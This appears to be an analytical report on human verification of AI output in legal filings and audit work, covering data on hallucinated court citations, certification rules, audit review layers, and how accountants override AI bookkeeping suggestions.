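Vaquill downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, and counted 1,492 US cases. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Only 116 of the lawyers' cases recorded a professional sanction, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers.

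*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) puts 64% of its 100 entries in the category for people without a lawyer and 18% in the category for lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear. The list includes suspected and disputed incidents, and Lee warns that the percentages don't establish which group makes more errors. To compare the groups, we would need to know how many AI-assisted documents each one files.

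The same problem affects comparisons between law firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. About 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. According to the ABA Journal, the ABA's 2024 survey found that 18% of solo lawyers used AI, compared with 46% of lawyers in firms of at least 100.

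Together, these figures could mean that solo lawyers check less carefully. But small practices make up much of the US profession, and they may file more court documents per lawyer who uses AI. At a large firm, a colleague may also catch an invented case before anyone outside sees it.

### Whether the number is falling

The database had 712 cases in December 2025, when Ochsner reported on it in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, and 2,334 less than a year later. Vaquill counted 4 US cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

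The quarterly figures are more informative than a running total, which can't fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

The decline may be smaller than it looks. Between October 10 and November 23, the database grew by 150 cases, more than the 117 it listed for the fourth quarter. Unless the quarterly figures were slightly out of date, some of the new cases were decided in earlier quarters, so the third-quarter figure could keep rising. The fourth quarter also had more than five weeks left.

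Some evidence also suggests that the models have not improved steadily. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the default model in free ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations in the resulting documents. The share that was invented, or that attached the wrong name to a real case, fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Their test ended with models from late 2025, so Charlotin could still be right about the tools people used in 2026.

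### Why the count gives no rate

The number of recorded cases is the product of four quantities:

**recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share of drafts with an invented citation × share of those that nobody corrects × share of uncorrected filings that reach the database**

Only the result is known. The third quantity comes closest to measuring checking, but changes in the other three can easily hide a change in it. The table shows two invented years in which AI puts a false citation in 20% of drafts and the database records one in ten of the uncorrected filings.

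| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Drafts with an invented citation | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Share that nobody corrects | 20% | 10% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 400 | 800 |
| Recorded cases | 40 | 80 |

If the number of cases of invented citations doubled while the share of AI-assisted filings containing one fell from 4% to 2%, a newspaper could report that the problem was twice as bad even though filers had become much better at catching errors.

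The opposite can happen when models improve. If only 5% of the 40,000 drafts in a third year contained an invented citation, but filers again missed 20% of these errors, the database would record 40 cases. Cases would have halved even though filers missed twice as large a share of the errors. So if Charlotin's explanation for the 2026 decline is right, the decline isn't evidence that people check more.

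A recorded case also doesn't show how the person who wrote the filing usually works. A lawyer who checked 49 of 50 citations can be recorded alongside one who checked none. Sometimes the court's decision explains what happened. For example, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 after concluding that she had used AI to draft much or all of a brief and then failed to verify it.

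In another case, a law clerk checked the first draft of a brief and found invented quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations in it.

### The search for a denominator

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 526 US cases for 2025. About 633,000 civil cases were pending in federal courts that year, according to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* The ratio of about one to 1,200 supports Charlotin's view that there aren't many cases, all things considered. It isn't a failure rate, because most of the pending lawsuits may have involved no AI, each can produce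 dozens of filings, and some of the 526 cases were in state courts.

A better denominator would be the number of filings written with AI. One study ran 1,600 federal filings by people without lawyers through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, and reported that AI-generated text rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026. If that is roughly right, the number of hallucination cases could have grown a great deal without anyone becoming less careful.

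Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* questions the estimate because the study relied on a benchmark that hadn't tested Pangram on legal text, and because AI detectors often flag human writing by mistake. Even a perfect detector couldn't show whether the person who filed AI-written text had looked up the cases.

Medical researchers have avoided part of this problem by checking references themselves instead of relying on readers to notice invented ones. A team led by Maxim Topaz looked up 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The number of invented references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. These figures cover papers written with and without AI, so they aren't the failure rate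 of AI-assisted papers.

### What it takes to check a citation

A lawyer who says she "checked the citations" may have read the decisions or only searched for them in a database. A search shows whether a case exists and has the right name, but she has to read the decision to find a misquotation, a wrong page number or a false account of what the court decided.

Legal Reader reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in US cases, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Invented citations are the easiest to prove, so the other two kinds are probably more common in filings than these percentages suggest.

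Liu and colleagues found that checking is becoming more work because newer models cite more cases per document, and the cases are less well known. If finding and reading each case took ten minutes, checking a brief with 30 citations would take five hours, which could use up much of the time that AI had saved. Lawyers facing sanctions have told courts that they lacked the time to check AI citations carefully, but these excuses are weak evidence of how long checking usually takes. When filers don't check their citations, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to do it.

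The researchers also tested whether AI could do the checking. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools. It found 84.4% of the errors and took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55.0%, which implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Errors are rarer in ordinary filings than in the test, so a larger share of its warnings would probably be wrong there.

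The agent also found more than ten citation mistakes that people had made in briefs filed before 2022. Lawyers therefore missed some errors before AI, and a fair measure of AI's effect would have to account for those older errors.

### Certificates and other records

UNC Law Library reports that the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require that filings verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit considered a general certification rule for AI but declined to adopt one, and that the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on a single firm after its lawyers had broken the rules.

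A certificate creates a record even for filings that nobody challenges, which Charlotin's database can't do. But like the insurance manager's click, it doesn't show how closely anyone checked the work. If every document carries the same statement, it also doesn't show who used AI.

Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes two further proposals. Oliver Roberts wants courts to report all AI-related sanctions to a central office, which would give a more complete count of caught cases but not of the total filings from which they came. Shay Elbaum proposes that filers attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite, though this isn't foolproof. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known case of this kind, when the lawyers' citations were questioned, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

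Certificates would be more useful if courts audited some of them. Court staff could draw 500 certified filings at random and look up every citation. If ten filings cited a decision that didn't exist, the court could estimate that about 2% of certificates were wrong on that point, including those no opponent had complained about. If filers also had to disclose AI use, the court could calculate a separate rate for AI-assisted filings. Neither rate would show how many invented citations lawyers had removed before filing.

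## Checking in accounting and audit

Auditors have to record who did each piece of work and who reviewed it, so their files contain data on review that surveys can't provide. Regulators read some of these files every year but publish little about how closely auditors check AI-assisted work. The best figures on accountants overruling AI come from a study of bookkeeping software.

### The layers of review

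An accountant keeps a company's books or prepares its accounts. An auditor works for a separate firm, examines those accounts and gives an opinion on whether they contain serious misstatements. During an audit, several people look at the same work in turn.

| Layer | What the person does | Usual record |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer | Tests, for example, whether 40 invoices match the sales ledger | A working paper with a name and date |
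| Reviewer, often a manager | Reads the working paper and raises questions | A sign-off, sometimes with the questions |
| Partner | Takes responsibility for the audit | Sign-offs on the file and a signature on the audit report |
| Quality reviewer from outside the team, on larger audits | Challenges the main judgements | A note of the review on the file |
| Outside inspector | Re-examines parts of a few finished audits | A private report to the firm and published totals |

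Auditing standards require the audit file to show the date and extent of each review. A firm that follows them reviews a large share of its work whether or not it uses AI, but the sign-offs alone are little evidence of how thorough the reviews were. Ordinary bookkeeping has fewer layers of review. In a small practice, a senior accountant may look over a junior's entries on screen and leave no record except her corrections.

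### What audit firms told regulators

Staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, spoke to auditors at mainly large firms for their *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024). At the time, the firms used generative AI mostly for administration and research, such as first drafts of memos, and some banned it from audit procedures. Some said their review policies hadn't changed, and they expected supervisors to review AI-assisted work as diligently as any other.

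These answers describe the firms' rules, not what reviewers did. The same diligence may also not be enough, because a manager who knows that juniors make arithmetic slips may not think to check whether a contract described in a fluent paragraph exists.

The US regulator has since changed its rules on electronic evidence, for example to cover outside information that a company gives its auditor in electronic form. According to the Federal Register (2024), the changes were due to apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, if the Securities and Exchange Commission approved them. Auditors will finish most of the first audits under these rules in 2027, so inspections can't yet show their effect.

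The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) looks more closely at how the six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve their tools. The FRC asked the firms for documents in April 2024, met each one that summer, and followed the approval process for a small sample of tools.

The review covers any technology that auditors use to assess risks or gather evidence. Much of this technology was conventional software, such as programs that analyse a company's accounting entries. Some firms had begun to use machine learning to find unusual transactions, but they used generative AI only for aids such as chatbots.

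For a tool that many audit teams will use, approval typically works like this:

1. Staff make a business case for buying or building the tool.
2. A central team tests it, for example by comparing its output with the output they expected or by reading its code.
3. The tool's owner, the firm's specialists in audit method and the business approve it.
4. Often, a few audit teams try it before the firm releases it to everyone.
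5. The firm usually repeats the approval when the tool changes. One firm also does so at least every three years.

When a team builds a tool for a single audit, most firms have the team assess it and keep a completed form on the audit file.

Most firms had well-established processes, but some had no written policy, and some had never formally approved certain older tools. Only two firms listed a tool's limitations on the approval form, while others described them in the training material. The firms also accepted that AI brought risks their existing processes might not cover, and were planning to change those processes.

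None of the six formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They monitored some widely used tools, but mainly to count the teams using them, typically for software licensing purposes.

Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025) presented this as a finding about AI, but the finding covered all automated tools and dates from a time when few of them used AI. The firms may still have checked the tools' output, since a firm can review every result without measuring whether its audits have improved.

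The missing measurement still matters because approval shows only how a tool performs in tests. A tool might pass by correctly flagging 98 of 100 suspicious entries. If it then produces 500 flags on a real audit and the team dismisses them all unread, the approval process won't detect this.

### Two ways to supervise the same technology

In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative AI and agents. The FRC was the first audit regulator to do so, and the Netherlands still had no concrete guidelines, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Britse toezichthouder* (2026), a Dutch trade report.

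The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) leaves the amount of human review to each firm's judgement. Review may be lighter if a tool has done well in tests and staff know how to use it. The guidance describes two hypothetical cases with very different amounts of checking.

In one example, AI summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings and cites the passages it relied on. The tool may help the auditor concentrate on the right pages, but she must still read the minutes and look more closely at any passage that is surprising or affects the assessment of risk.

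In the other, AI reads a company's sales contracts and gives each one a risk score. Auditors then test every contract above a certain score. Nobody has to review the scores individually. The auditor considers only whether the overall result fits what she knows about the company, and answers any questions the tool passes to her.

The lighter check is easier to defend because auditors normally test only a sample of contracts. If a company has 1,000 contracts and the auditors test 60, the tool changes which 60 they choose, but the other 940 go untested with or without it.

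But the auditors are much more likely to notice when the tool scores a harmless contract too high than when it scores a risky one too low. They test the high-scoring contract and find nothing wrong, but they probably never open the low-scoring one. The firm in the example relies mainly on testing the tool before release to keep such misses rare. It could also have someone read 50 low-scoring contracts chosen at random. If none of them were risky, the firm could be fairly confident that fewer than about 6% of all low-scoring contracts were.

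In both examples, the audit file includes a record. In the contracts example, the auditor notes which contracts the tool selected, the risks it found in them and the tests she carried out. The firm keeps most other information about the tool centrally, which the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) also allows. Someone who reads only the audit file may therefore not learn how often the tool failed in testing.

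According to a notice on the web version of the 2026 guidance, the FRC used AI to convert it from a PDF and "no human verification has been conducted". One sentence in the web version breaks off and starts again, though the original may contain the same mistake.

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that by July 2026 some firms were using generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write documentation. Inspectors had seen only limited use of it in the past year, probably in part because they examine finished audits. They more often saw established techniques, such as software that scores transactions for risk or matches them to evidence. The FRC said it would review how the largest firms control and monitor generative AI, and publish the findings.

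### When accountants overrule the AI

Thomson Reuters' 2026 survey included accountants as well as lawyers, but measured only adoption. *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, comes closer to measuring checking. It combines a survey of 277 accountants with records of hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms.

The survey is a poor guide to how many accountants use AI. The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) reports that nine respondents worked for the software company that helped with the study, and nearly all the others used its product. CFO Dive reports that 62% were concerned about errors, but that doesn't show how many accountants check the AI's work.

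Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week. They also moved about 8.5% of their time, or 3.4 hours in a 40-hour week, away from routine work. According to Trullion, a company that sells accounting software, they spent that time talking with clients and on analysis and quality assurance. Some of it may therefore have gone into checking, but the total doesn't show how much.

The 55% may overstate AI's effect if the early users were already more productive, as they were at the software firm that He and colleagues studied.

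The study also reports better bookkeeping at firms using AI, which finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept general ledgers (the main record of a company's transactions) that were 12% more detailed. Speed and detail are useful, but they don't show that the entries are correct. For example, an AI that splits "office costs" into software, postage and stationery makes the ledger more detailed even if it wrongly records a printer lease as stationery.

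The software's confidence scores estimate how likely it is that the AI has put a transaction in the right category. PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports that experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low, while less experienced ones sometimes accepted the AI's answer even then. Choi and Xie suggest that inexperienced accountants may also make the opposite mistake and use too few of the AI's suggestions.

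Checking mainly the transactions with low confidence scores can work well if the scores are reliable. For example, an AI might be confident about 900 of 1,000 transactions and wrong on 1% of those, and unsure about the other 100 and wrong on 30%. An accountant who checks only the 100 uncertain transactions reviews 10% of the total and can catch 30 of the 39 errors, or 77%. If the AI is instead wrong on 5% of the transactions it is confident about, she can catch only 40% of the errors by checking the same 100.

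These records come closer to measuring checking than any survey answer does, because they link what the AI suggested to what the accountant did with it. But, as with approvals in Claude Code, acceptance alone doesn't show whether anyone looked at the suggestion. To judge how well a junior accountant checks, researchers would need to know which of the AI's answers were wrong and how many of those the junior accepted.

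Stanford GSB, the business school where Choi works, describes the juniors' behaviour as early evidence that AI errors may be getting past human checks. The harm depends partly on whether the senior who reviews a junior's books catches the mistake, which is more likely if she sees the low score as well as the final category. In the longer run, fewer seniors may be able to catch such mistakes, because accountants who have never worked without AI may have had less practice in recognising a wrong entry. MIT Sloan asks how firms should prepare for these accountants.

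### What inspection files could add

An outside inspector can go back to the original evidence and judge whether the reviewer should have objected. Inspections can therefore find errors that every earlier check missed, which most other data on checking can't reveal.

In its 2025–26 cycle, the FRC inspected 116 audits, 103 of them at the six largest firms, and judged that 79% needed no more than limited improvements. Professional bodies inspected another 1,252 audit files in 2025, mostly for smaller or private companies.

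The FRC sorts its main published findings by accounting subject and doesn't break them down by whether AI helped with the work. Inspectors found problems in 49% of the audits where they looked at impairment (reducing the recorded value of assets that have lost worth) and in 24% of those where they looked at revenue. The FRC also lists weak supervision and senior reviewers getting involved too late among the common causes of poor audits, but doesn't say how often either occurred.

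Inspectors could fill this gap by recording, for each AI-assisted procedure they examine, what the AI produced, what the audit team changed, and which errors remained. With enough cases, the FRC could estimate what share of the AI's errors reviewers catch. But inspectors would need the AI's original output. In the FRC's example about board minutes, the auditor records that she used the tool and how it affected her work, but the example doesn't mention keeping the AI's summary on the audit file. Without the summary, an inspector can't tell how many mistakes she corrected.

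A single year of FRC inspections would also cover too few audits to estimate the rate of missed errors precisely. If 20 of the 116 audits included AI-assisted work and inspectors found a missed error in three of those 20, the rate would be 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Adding the professional bodies' inspections would narrow that range.

The FRC mostly chooses audits with higher risk or more importance to the market. This time it also included some lower-risk audits at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality, which reduces the concern that its selection skews the results.

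The FRC separately reviews companies' annual reports. In the year to March 2026 it examined those of 248 organisations, and 14 had to restate part of their accounts. Eversheds Sutherland's *Insights From The FRC Annual Review Of Corporate Reporting* (2026) notes that the FRC now expects companies to maintain effective oversight and control where they use AI in reporting. Reviewing a published report can reveal an error, but not whether AI wrote the passage or who read it before publication.

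Inspectors may read less of some audit files in future. City AM's *Regulator unveils major overhaul to its audit supervision* reports that the FRC is moving its main focus from individual audits to firms' overall quality systems. The FRC also plans narrower inspections at smaller firms. These changes would leave less evidence of what reviewers missed on particular audits, but could give the regulator more access to the records firms keep centrally, including how often each AI tool failed its tests.
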